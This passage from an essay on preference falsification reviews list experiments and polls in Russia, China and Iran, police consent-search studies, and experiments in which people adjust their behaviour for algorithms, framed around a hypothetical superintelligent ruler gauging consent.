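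Iran had another wave of protest in January 2026, and this time it was obvious that many people opposed the government. The government responded with one of the deadliest crackdowns in the Islamic Republic's history, killing thousands of people according to Nasri. It also brought in militiamen from Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Nasri takes as a sign that it had too few loyal forces of its own. A nearly total internet blackout from January 8 hid the scale of the killing from the outside world for days. The blackout would also have made it hard for Iranians to learn how many others were protesting.

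The government survived the protests. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on March 8. The war was still unresolved in late November, when the think tank Defense Priorities was publishing arguments for ending it. If the Islamic Republic does fall, it will be hard to separate the effects of public opposition and the war.

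Nasri calls the government deeply unpopular and wants outside powers to exploit divisions within its armed forces, so the essay is not a neutral estimate of opinion. The protests are still strong evidence that those who joined opposed the government, because joining was so dangerous. In the earlier shopkeeper example, a severe penalty made obedience nearly worthless as evidence of approval, but it makes refusal stronger evidence of disapproval. If refusal carries no penalty, a single refusal lowers the estimated probability that the shopkeeper approves from 50% to 12%. If the penalty is ruin, the same refusal lowers it to about 2%, since a supporter would be even less likely than an opponent to risk ruin by mistake. This calculation extends the formula Freedman and colleagues used. It applies only to the person who refuses, so it doesn't show what the people who stayed home wanted.

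The contrast with 1979 is also a reason not to treat a government's survival as a sign of consent. The Shah wavered and fell, but later leaders of the Islamic Republic had protesters shot and stayed in power. Their survival is evidence about the loyalty and firepower of the security forces. The protests against them could have ended differently if the regular army had refused to stand aside.

### What collapses leave out

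Writers on preference falsification choose these cases because the governments fell. Suppose 100 governments report overwhelming support and two collapse within a decade. Perhaps 20 of the 100 are secretly hated and each of those has a 10% chance of falling in that time, or perhaps 80 are hated and each has a 2.5% chance. If popular governments never fall, we would expect two collapses in either case. A historian who studied only those two would find hidden opposition both times and might conclude that reports of overwhelming support are always false. But the historian could not tell from the two collapses whether 18 or 78 of the 98 surviving governments were also hated.

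This literature rarely covers governments that are truly popular. They hold rallies, receive applause and remain in office, as feared governments do until they fall. A convincing test would start with every government for which a survey or election result exists and record what happened to each. Even this would not be enough to measure hidden opposition, because winning or losing a war can also determine whether a government survives, however popular it is.

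Testimony given after a collapse is distorted in its own ways. Kotkin and Gross begin their book with *12:08 East of Bucharest*, a Romanian film in which a television host asks whether a revolution took place in their town. A teacher insists that he was protesting in the square before 12:08, when Ceaușescu's helicopter left and protest became safe. A caller who was on guard there says he is lying, and another remembers him drinking in a bar all day. The film is fiction, but a real interviewer asking about 1989 would face the same problem, usually without a second witness to check the account.

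Interviews with former East Germans have other problems. Gieseke (2015) points out that the economic and social crisis after unification strongly affected what people remembered. Researchers have also interviewed mostly those who stayed in the East, although millions had left for the West before and after 1989. If the people most opposed to the old government were more likely to leave, such interviews would make it look more popular than it was. Exaggerated stories of resistance would make it look less popular, and nobody knows which error is larger.

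Older documents do not fully solve this problem. East Germans sent the authorities petitions with requests and complaints, and they wrote them without knowing that the state would disappear. But Gieseke notes that a petition worked by presenting personal wishes in terms the system accepted. People therefore wrote about a narrow range of subjects, sometimes with great skill, and kept to what they were allowed to say. A historian cannot tell from a respectful letter about a leaking roof whether the writer respected the government.

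## Surveys that let people hide their answers

Survey researchers have tried to measure how many people hide their opposition to a government while it is still in power, since its collapse rarely reveals the number. They ask questions in a form that conceals each person's answer. Most of their evidence comes from Russia and China. Some studies find that nearly everyone who professes support means it, while others find that about a quarter of the population is pretending.

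### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football," and agrees with 1.9 of them on average. The treatment group sees the same four plus "I support the leader," and agrees with 2.5 on average. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.6 should come from the added statement, so about 60% of people support the leader. The researcher can't tell whether a particular person in the treatment group who answered "two" supports the leader, because that person could have agreed with any two of the five statements.

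The method assumes that people count honestly and that the added statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with nothing on the list, since answering "zero" reveals that they don't support the leader. If 10% of the treatment group would truthfully answer "zero" and half of them say "one" to be safe, the group's average rises by 0.05 and estimated support goes from 60% to 65%.

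Researchers choose the harmless items so that few people will count none or all of them. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked people in China how many of four groups they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Most people trust at least one of these groups but don't trust drug users, so no more than 5.5% of the control group answered zero or four.

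A list gives a much less precise estimate than a direct question. Only half the respondents see the statement about the leader, and everyone's count also depends on what they think of football. With values typical of past list experiments, the 60% estimate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with about two if all 2,000 people answered a direct question. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

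A direct question can therefore give a better estimate even if some people lie. With 1,000 respondents, a list is likely to come closer to the truth only if lying distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 points, a figure that *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects slightly from the original article. With the same number of respondents, the distortion would have to exceed 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting that people are lying at all. A ruler that could survey millions would not have this problem with sample size, though people could still miscount.

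### Russia and the Castro test

In January 2015, 86% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities as president. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments to test whether these answers were sincere in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). The control group saw the names of three other politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. The treatment group also saw Putin's name and supported 1.92, which puts his support at 81%. A second list used Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin instead, and the researchers ran both lists again in March. Each round had about 1,600 respondents, and all four estimates fell between 79% and 81%, within ten points of the direct answers.

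Even this small gap might not have come from fear. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, which is called artificial deflation. In the example above, if 15% of the treatment group overlooked one statement they agreed with, the estimate would fall from 60% to 45% even if nobody lied. Frye and colleagues tested for this with a placebo list that added Fidel Castro instead of Putin. Russians had no obvious reason to lie about the former Cuban leader, yet his estimated support was nine points lower with the list than with the direct question.

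The researchers repeated the work between November 2020 and June 2022. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the police arrested him when he returned to the country in January 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, four months before the last survey. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, report much larger gaps than in 2015, but the gaps for placebo figures had grown too:

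| Figure and date | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2021 (two lists) | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2021 (two lists) | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
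| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular in early 2021 as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some false support. Without the placebos, his list figures would suggest that most Russians did not support him. But if fear caused the gap between his list and direct figures, Russians must have been about as afraid to speak honestly about Castro and Brezhnev, both long out of power, and not at all afraid to admit supporting Navalny, who was in prison. Frye and colleagues find this implausible. If lists instead understate everyone's support, Navalny's true support was well above the 22% who admitted it.

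Careless answers might also push every estimate toward 50%, which would lower the figures for popular people and raise them for unpopular ones. This could explain why Navalny's support held up. It does not fit the drop in Grudinin's support from 30% to 18%, or in Castro's from just above 50% to well below it.

The placebo allows a rough correction. In June 2022 the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, so if artificial deflation affected both equally, about seven points of Putin's support were false. The margin of error on that estimate is about 12 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no false support to 19 points. Frye and colleagues also tried lists that used statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of other leaders' names. On these, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same subtraction gives no sign of false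 support. The subtraction is an inference from their figures, and they warn that deflation may differ between politicians.

The change in Putin's support over time may be easier to trust than its level. Between June 2021 and June 2022, his support rose by 15 points both when people answered directly and on the list of historical leaders. If the list's faults stayed the same, the increase after the invasion was real. But part of it could be false if more respondents had come to distrust both kinds of question.

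None of these surveys covers people who refused to take part, and the list format protects only people who see the list. In the later rounds, between 43% and 54% of the people interviewers approached cooperated.

### China

List experiments in China have produced estimates of false support ranging from almost none to a great deal. Wenfang Tang's, one of the earliest, was part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. When asked directly, 92% of a nationally representative sample said they trusted the central government, while the estimate from the list experiment was 88%.

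Later online studies found larger gaps between direct answers and list estimates. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) asked four common questions about regime support in a web survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people between April and June 2018 and found that 90.4% said they trusted the central government when asked directly, while the list estimate was 76.7%. In two more online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, about 94% said directly that they supported President Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. More than 85% said directly that China's system of government was best, but the list estimates were only slightly more than half.

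If the lists are right, they also give the concealment rate among opponents:

| Survey | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Implied concealment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China 2012–13, face to face (trust in central government) | 92% | 88% | 33% |
| China 2018, online (trust in central government) | 90.4% | 76.7% | 59% |
| China 2020, online (support for Xi) | About 94% | 65–70% | About 80% |
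| Russia, January 2015, face to face (support for Putin) | 86% | 81% | 26% |

The last column is inferred from the published figures with the formula from the 97% example. Even Tang's four-point gap would mean that a third of the people who distrusted the government hid their distrust.

Part of the variation comes from how the researchers reached people. Respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count list items on their fingers, which lets the interviewer see which ones they chose. Someone could also check some of the harmless items in Tang's list, such as weekly attendance at sports matches. Both problems would have made the list feel less private and the gap smaller. Online samples are younger and better educated than the national population, and Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. An online sample could therefore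 make concealment look more common than it is nationally.

The surveys were also years apart and asked about different things. Nicholson and Huang suggest that real trust may have fallen somewhat between 2012–13 and 2018 and that the question may have become more sensitive. In their own survey, the gap between direct answers and the list estimate was only 5.3 points for trust in local government, but about 23 points for the abolition of China's presidential term limit, which had happened shortly before. Of the people who took a side, 59.6% said they supported the abolition. The list estimate was 37%, although its margin of error was wide enough to include a majority. Even among people who chose "neither support nor oppose," the list estimate of support was only 44%, so many of the neutral answers were probably hidden opposition.

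Some people may praise the central government out of politeness, not only out of fear. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behavior to make a good impression. People high in self-monitoring overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but not their trust in local government or their support for abolishing the term limit.

The Russian placebos cast doubt on all these gaps. If lists in China lowered measured support by 14 to 22 points, as they did for Castro, that could explain the whole gap that Nicholson and Huang found and most of the one in 2020. But we can't assume the same correction applies to China, because Frye and colleagues mention an online list experiment that seems to have inflated Putin's support.

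People may also have held back on the lists themselves. In 2020, estimated support was higher for Xi personally than for the system of government. This could mean people were still careful when a list included Xi's name, or equally that they liked him more than the system.

### Polls of Iranians that disagree

Two research groups have polled Iranians for years and reached almost opposite conclusions. GAMAAN, a foundation in the Netherlands, surveys people anonymously online. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (Maleki, 2025) analyzes its June 2024 survey, which 77,216 people in Iran completed. After weighting, about 60% wanted either regime change or a transition away from the Islamic Republic. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) polls by telephone. In its survey that same year, 80% disagreed that another form of government should replace the Islamic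 Republic, according to *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?* (Carl, 2026).

The two polls asked different questions, but suppose they measured the same opinion. If 60% of Iranians want the system replaced, at least two-thirds of them hid this from the telephone interviewers. If only 20% do, those people must have been six times as likely as everyone else to take the online survey, even after GAMAAN's corrections. If the true figure is 40%, half of them hid their view on the telephone, and they were a little over twice as likely as everyone else to take the online survey. We cannot tell from the two polls which of these is right, so this is another identification problem.

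GAMAAN argues that telephone and face-to-face polls cannot produce valid results in Iran because people censor or change their answers out of fear of the state. In *VPN Sampling*, Maleki says the error on sensitive questions could be as high as 50 points. GAMAAN instead sends its questionnaires through VPNs, software that many Iranians use to get around internet censorship. Critics reply that people who dislike the government have more reason to install VPNs and to answer questions about politics once they have them.

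GAMAAN's most recent survey, in June 2026, shows how much correction its samples need. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026) reports that before weighting, 77% of the 31,450 respondents were men, compared with 52% of literate Iranians aged 15 and over. Five percent lived in rural areas, compared with 20%, and 8% were under 30, compared with 28%. Weighting makes each young or rural respondent count for more, which leaves the survey about as precise as one of 6,211 people. Weighting does not correct for political views that make people more likely to take part. After weighting, 13% preferred the Islamic Republic, 34% some form of monarchy and 28% a republic.

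Maleki checks the sample against a face-to-face World Values Survey from 2020. The two surveys nearly agree on family and work, which few people have reason to lie about. But 69% said in 2020 that religion was very important in their lives, compared with 22% in GAMAAN's survey. GAMAAN takes the agreement as a sign that its sample is representative and the disagreement as a sign that people lied to the interviewers in 2020. However, religious and secular people both care about their families and jobs, so a sample with far too many secular people could match the World Values Survey on those questions and still be wrong about religion.

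CISSM's telephone polls have a stronger sampling method. CISSM's *Methodological Note to “Trump’s Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance”* (2026) explains that its pollster dials random landline numbers in all 31 provinces and interviews about 1,000 people each time. In March 2023 it reached a quarter of the sample on mobile phones, and their answers were almost the same as those of people reached by landline. CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion At the Start of the Raisi Administration* (2021) reports that 19.8% of respondents said they followed BBC Persian's television news, which amounts to 11.9 million adults, close to the broadcaster's own estimate of 13 million. This is some evidence that respondents answered candidly, since a frightened person might hide that they watch a foreign channel critical of the government.

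CISSM also used a weaker test, checking how many people simply repeated the government's positions. In 2019 and 2021, fewer than 6% did so on every question. But a person can complain about the economy and still be afraid to say that the Islamic Republic should end, just as Bangladeshis may have felt safer criticizing prices than the prime minister.

CISSM has also used a list experiment. Carl reports that the share of people who expected Iran's system of government to change was only slightly higher in this experiment than under direct questioning, and takes this as a sign that few people were hiding their beliefs. But the experiment measured what people expected, and someone can want the system to end without expecting it to.

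Some people stay guarded even in an anonymous survey. When GAMAAN asked in June 2026 whether respondents had joined the January protests, 25% said yes, 50% said no, and 25% did not know or preferred not to answer. Almost everyone knows whether they went to a protest, so most of the last group were probably avoiding the question. If the others told the truth, the share of the sample that joined the protests was between 25% and 50%.

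### Nonresponse as a sign of fear

A refusal to answer may be evidence of fear. In *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), Shen and Truex compare how often people in different countries skip questions about the government. In many authoritarian countries, people skip them no more often than in democracies, which suggests that the questions are not very sensitive there. People skip them more often where nobody can compete for the top office in an election. This fits the idea that people hide more from rulers they can't remove, though few other studies compare how guarded people are under different kinds of government.

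But frightened people may say they approve instead of skipping a question if they think "don't know" will look suspicious. Nonresponse could therefore rise with mild fear and fall when fear is severe. In the superintelligence example, 97% approved, so at most 3% could have declined to answer. Nonresponse could be that low because people were content or because they thought silence was dangerous.

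The people who skip sensitive questions may also differ from those who answer them falsely. In China, nonresponse is higher among older people and those in the lower and middle classes, whereas Robinson and Tannenberg's list experiments suggested more falsification among the young and the wealthy. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* describes how researchers often cite nonresponse to support other evidence of concealment, but here the two kinds of evidence point to different groups.

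Researchers commonly compare people's answers to sensitive and harmless questions, but they rely on their own knowledge of the country to decide which questions are sensitive. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, propose a newer approach that uses latent profile analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents by their whole pattern of answers.

### How common concealment is

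Blair and colleagues combined 21 list experiments on support for authoritarian governments and leaders. On average, support was 14.2 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than when they answered through a list. A new study would have an even chance of finding a gap between 4.5 and 23.9 points. Across 13 studies, people also understated their opposition by about eight points. Gaps on most other sensitive subjects were smaller, and those for racial and religious prejudice were close to zero.

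The average gap of 14 points may be too high. It measures lying only if the lists work properly. Standard checks on the lists used by Frye and colleagues showed little wrong apart from artificial deflation, which the researchers diagnosed with placebos. If earlier studies had the same fault, part of their gaps came from miscounting. Several researchers also told Blair and colleagues that they had run list experiments that found nothing and left them unpublished. But people who did not trust the lists would have hidden their opposition there too, which would make the measured gap too small.

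Titova and colleagues suggest that preference falsification may be more limited than people commonly assume, and that direct questions may sometimes work better than list experiments. The Russian results from 2015, Tang's results from China, and Shen and Truex's finding on nonresponse support this view. The Chinese surveys of 2020 count against it, and so do GAMAAN's, if its samples are sound. The best-supported conclusion is that most Russians really did support Putin in 2015 and that most Chinese people probably support their central government, though the share in China could be anywhere from just over half to almost nine in ten. On a narrower question, such as the presidential term limit, apparent majority support may be false.

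The dispute is partly about whether to count people who pretend as a share of the population or of the ruler's opponents. If 97% of people profess support for a ruler and 90% really support the ruler, the 7% who are pretending make up 70% of the opponents. Where a ruler is popular, most people can be sincere even though most opponents are hiding their views.

None of these figures shows how concealment would change under a much more powerful ruler. The concealment rates implied by the lists are higher in China than in Russia in 2015, but the surveys differed in too many ways to attribute this to repression. Applying the average correction to the superintelligence's survey would reduce its 97% approval to about 83%. This assumes that people are no more afraid of the superintelligence than they were of the governments in those 21 studies. Some people may also have sincerely supported their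 government only because it seemed popular, and a list would count this as real support.

### What respondents have to believe

According to Blair and colleagues, people distort their answers only if they have some person or organization in mind, believe that it can work out what they answered, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect a different answer to harm them or others. A list experiment targets the second condition by persuading people that nobody can tell what they answered.

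Randomized response surveys also depend on respondents believing that their answers are hidden. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they say they oppose the leader whatever they think, and if it lands tails, they tell the truth. When 70% of people say they oppose the leader, about 50 of those 70 points come from people who flipped heads. The remaining 20 come from the half who flipped tails and answered truthfully, so about 40% of the population are opponents. Nobody can tell whether a particular person gave their own opinion or followed the coin, but a respondent who suspects a hidden camera would be safer saying that they support the leader.

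In *Anonymity sampling*, Maleki and Tamimi Arab argue that promises of confidentiality do not reassure people in Iran. They distinguish confidentiality, where the pollster could identify people but promises not to, from anonymity, where the pollster cannot identify them.

Real anonymity does not help if people don't believe in it. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa (2026) tested whether surveillance makes people censor themselves, using a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. The average effect was 3.3 points, and it came entirely from people who followed news from outside the country. Karpa concludes that privacy tools do not easily undo this effect once people have surveillance in mind. If the same holds in Iran, the people most likely to receive GAMAAN's questionnaire through a VPN may also be among the most cautious about answering it.

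A list can also stop protecting people when the asker knows a lot about them. Suppose the asker knows from other records that a woman agrees with exactly two of the four harmless statements. If her list also includes the leader and she answers "two," she has revealed that she does not support the leader, and if she answers "three," she has claimed that she does. An ordinary pollster could rarely work this out, but people might reasonably expect a superintelligence to. Those who did would have as much reason to lie on the list as in answer to a direct question.

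## Experiments on saying yes and on being watched

Surveys in Russia, China and Iran cannot easily separate fear of the government from other influences on people's answers, because everyone there lives under the government's power. In an experiment, researchers can choose the pressure, apply it to people picked at random and compare them with people who did not face it. The pressure is usually mild. Participants in the laboratory experiments described here could go home afterward and did not risk losing a job or being arrested.

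### Handing over a phone

American police can search someone without a warrant if that person agrees voluntarily, so courts often have to judge whether someone who said yes felt free to say no. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested how well outsiders can judge this. They brought 203 students into a university laboratory. An undergraduate assistant in ordinary clothes asked 103 of them to unlock and hand over their phones so that the assistant could take them out of the room and check for some things. The other 100 read a description of the same request and predicted what they would do.

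Of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones, 100 (97%) did. Only 28% of those who imagined the request said they would comply, and 14% said a reasonable person would. Half of the students kept sensitive information such as passwords on their phones, yet fewer than ten asked why the assistant wanted the phones.

Afterward the students rated how free, pressured, comfortable and awkward they had felt, and how easy it would have been to refuse. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most free, those who had faced the request averaged 3.3. Those who had only imagined it expected to feel freer, averaging 4.1. A score of 3.3 is a little below the middle of the scale, so the typical student felt some pressure but didn't feel that refusing was impossible. That much pressure was enough for 97% to say yes to an undergraduate who had made no threats, the same percentage that the superintelligence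 got in its survey.

In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns found a similar gap when they repeated the phone request, when they asked to search people's bags instead, and when they went beyond students to a more representative sample. The gap persisted when they paid people for accurate predictions.

Suppose that the predictions show how many people were really willing. The formula for the concealment rate then gives the share of unwilling people who complied anyway:

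| Experiment | Predicted that they would comply | Complied when asked | Implied share of unwilling people who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 2019, first experiment | 28% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone, 2019, second experiment | 12% | 90% | 89% |
| The same, with a notice of the right to refuse | 30% | 83% | 76% |
| Phone, 2024 | 27% | 92% | 89% |

The last column is inferred from the published figures and is probably too high. People may overestimate how much they would mind a request, and some who complied may have been fully willing. But not all of them were at ease with what they had done. In the second experiment, 17 of the 91 people who handed over their phones said that a reasonable person would have refused.

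That experiment also tested a popular reform, telling people that they may refuse. The assistant told half of the participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Of those who got this notice, 81% said they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30% of the others. Compliance fell only from 90% to 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people who got the notice did not report feeling significantly freer. Because only 105 people faced the request, the notice could have had no effect or could have reduced compliance by as much as 20 points. It did not produce anything close to the widespread refusal that people had predicted.

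Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons rather than because they are uninformed about their rights. This adds a difficulty for a kind ruler, who might hope to correct a false belief about punishment like the one that made the shopkeeper in the earlier example obey. Most of the students who heard the notice correctly understood their rights and complied anyway. An algorithm inferring their preferences would have to include the awkwardness of refusing in their choice set, and no list of the ruler's penalties would include it.

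People who face real authority may also doubt what they are told. Sommers and Bohns discuss a study of highway stops in Ohio, in which the share of drivers who agreed to a search did not fall after the state required police to tell drivers they were free to leave. Many drivers said later that they had expected the police to search the car whatever they answered, and some who refused were searched anyway. In Los Angeles, police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. People whom Sommers and Bohns surveyed online guessed, on average, that about 65% had agreed.

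A ruler that appeals to hypothetical consent claims that people would have agreed had it asked them. Going by these results, 28% might say they would agree if asked to imagine the request, while 97% might agree if asked in person. A superintelligence could learn to predict both figures accurately and would still need a reason to treat one of them as the measure of consent. If it chose the 97%, it would be counting the pressure of being asked as willingness. Human observers might not correct the mistake, since people who only imagined the request overestimated how free others would feel.

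### Behaving for an algorithm

People also change their behavior when they think a machine is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analyzed results for 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Listeners could like, dislike, skip or replay each song. The player chose songs at random throughout, so nothing listeners did affected what they heard next.

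The researchers varied what they told people. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the remaining third nothing about how it worked.

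Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered to the algorithm used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. Both groups heard songs from the same random pool, and there is no reason to think that one group had stronger opinions about them. A company that compared the two groups' clicks without knowing what each had been told might conclude that one audience cared much more about music.

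Cen and colleagues designed the experiment to look for changes that a wish to please the experimenters would not predict. Someone who hears that likes matter might press the button more because the study seems to call for it. But the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, and people who read them used the like and dislike buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than people who received no information. Separately, the promise of recommendations led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip more songs within the first five seconds and click 6.9 more times on controls such as pause. Nobody had told them that the player recorded those other clicks.

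A wish to please is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. If people were trying to steer their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no significant difference between them and those who expected none. They suggest that people already believed likes matter most, and that some may steer algorithms out of habit. It is also possible that people with no recommendations to gain were being helpful. Information about the algorithm also had no significant effect on average listening time.

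In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behavior to the algorithms on the platforms they used in daily life. Some ignored things they liked because they did not want to see too many similar ones. Others kept several accounts for different moods. These participants were trying to influence what the algorithm showed them, so a system that treated their clicks as direct evidence of their tastes would get those tastes wrong.

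The listeners who clicked more had an interest in the algorithm understanding them, and the count included dislikes as well as likes, so the extra clicks were not flattery. If a ruler announced that it judged public opinion by letters of complaint, people who wanted better roads might write more letters and stop mentioning the roads elsewhere. The letters could then become more informative and other records less so. If the ruler compared the number of letters before and after its announcement, it would mistake the increase for a rise in discontent.

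### Guessing what an AI wants

Job applicants have less reason to want to be assessed accurately. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, that tested whether people present themselves differently to an AI than to a human. In most of the studies, participants learned whether an AI or a person would assess them, then described how analytical or intuitive they were.

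One study also included people who expected no assessment. They rated their analytical thinking 5.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting an AI assessor raised the ratings more than twice as much as expecting a human one. The difference between 5.60 and 5.85 is small, but it could matter to an employer with a strict cutoff. If a job required a score above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

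The change came from what people believed the AI valued. Most assumed it would prefer analytical people to intuitive ones. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition, those participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor did. The AI assessor was the same in both cases, so changing what people believed about it was enough to reverse the bias.

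Many of the studies used imagined applications, but others used real ones. In one, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes to describe themselves, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they joined a pool of paid research participants. They ranked analytical attributes higher when an algorithm would judge them. Telling people that a human would make the final decision after an AI had assessed them, as some employers do, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

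A superintelligence's subjects would also have to guess what it wanted. In Kuran's model everyone knows what the government would like to hear, so public opinion is biased toward the government. If people are unsure what a ruler values, their answers could be biased in a direction the ruler neither intended nor expects. In an exploratory analysis, Goergen and colleagues found that people facing an AI also played down their creativity and their attention to ethical and social considerations. Subjects who thought an AI ruler respected only logic might leave out their moral objections, even if the ruler particularly wanted to hear them.

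If the ruler told people that it welcomed criticism and they believed this, some would criticize it more because they were less afraid, and others because criticism had become the way to make a good impression. Both motives would increase criticism, so the ruler could not tell from the amount how much of it was sincere.

### Refusing in order to teach

In a series of bargaining experiments, people acted less satisfied when an AI was learning from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

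In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). The second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, so the hope of a better deal later does not seem to have been the main reason for rejecting them.

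People can keep behaving differently after the reason for the change is gone. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments in which people who had trained an AI later played again, after learning that nobody would use their new choices for training. They kept rejecting offers at the higher rate. A ruler that stopped recording behavior to see how people naturally acted might therefore still observe habits that its recording had created.

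It is less clear why people did this. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by Treiman, Ho and Kool, supports this reading. People in its three experiments rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more both immediately and in later rounds. In the 2023 experiments, participants who were training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and the control group did not, so some of those training the AI may have been reacting to a reminder of being watched.

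Participants treated offers from an AI much like offers from another person, although several earlier studies had found a difference. In these experiments, at least, people changed their behavior when they thought an AI would learn from it, but not merely because they were dealing with an AI.

Rejecting an offer that one would otherwise accept makes a person look harder to satisfy than they are. Nobody was pressing these players to reject anything, so this is not preference falsification in Kuran's sense, but it can mislead an observer just as much. The formula for the superintelligence's survey assumed that supporters always say they approve. Suppose instead that each supporter expresses disapproval with probability *e*, perhaps to push the ruler to do better. The share who express approval is then

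*s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If a survey finds 60% approval and 30% of opponents conceal their views, true support depends on *e*, the share of supporters who say they disapprove. True support is 43% when *e* is zero and 75% when *e* is 30%. It is 60% when *e* is 20%, because the two errors cancel out. A ruler that corrected only for fear would underestimate its support in both cases where *e* is above zero. This extension is an inference from the bargaining results, and it would make little difference to the 97% survey, in which at most 3% of people expressed disapproval for any reason.

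The exaggeration would probably shrink as the stakes grew. Players received 5% of the money from one randomly chosen round, so a player who rejected a $3 offer gave up at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues point out that people in other experiments accept more unfair offers when more money is involved. A powerful ruler could also punish people for refusing, which the proposer in the game could not do. People who bargain freely with an AI over a few cents might accept almost any terms from one that controlled their income.

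### Reminders of surveillance

Experiments that remind people of surveillance measure only the added effect of the reminder. Karpa found a small average effect in Kazakhstan, but this doesn't show that surveillance has little influence on most people. The control group also lived in Kazakhstan, knew what kind of state it was, and may have been careful before anyone mentioned surveillance.

Suppose 60% of a government's opponents hide their views on an ordinary day, and 63% do so after reading about surveillance. An experiment would find an effect of three percentage points. But if only 10% would hide their views when sure nobody was watching, the full effect of surveillance is 53 points, and the experiment has missed nearly all of it. The error grows as people become more used to being watched. In a country where every opponent already hid their views, a reminder would have no effect, and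 the result would look the same as in a country where nobody was afraid.

The music experiment largely avoided this problem because its participants had no history with the player, though they brought habits from other platforms. Laboratory studies can create a comparison group that faces almost none of the pressure being studied, but only when that pressure is weak and new. Studies in repressive countries involve pressure that matters but lack such a group. A small effect in either kind of study is therefore poor evidence that an overwhelming ruler would have a small effect.

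### Groups that keep a norm they dislike

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether a group can get stuck in the way Kuran describes, with each member waiting for the others. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) had groups play a game that rewarded players for making the same choice as others. Each player preferred one of two options, such as blue or green, as the group's common choice. These preferences changed gradually during the game, so a group could settle on blue while most members preferred it and still be choosing blue after most had come to prefer green.

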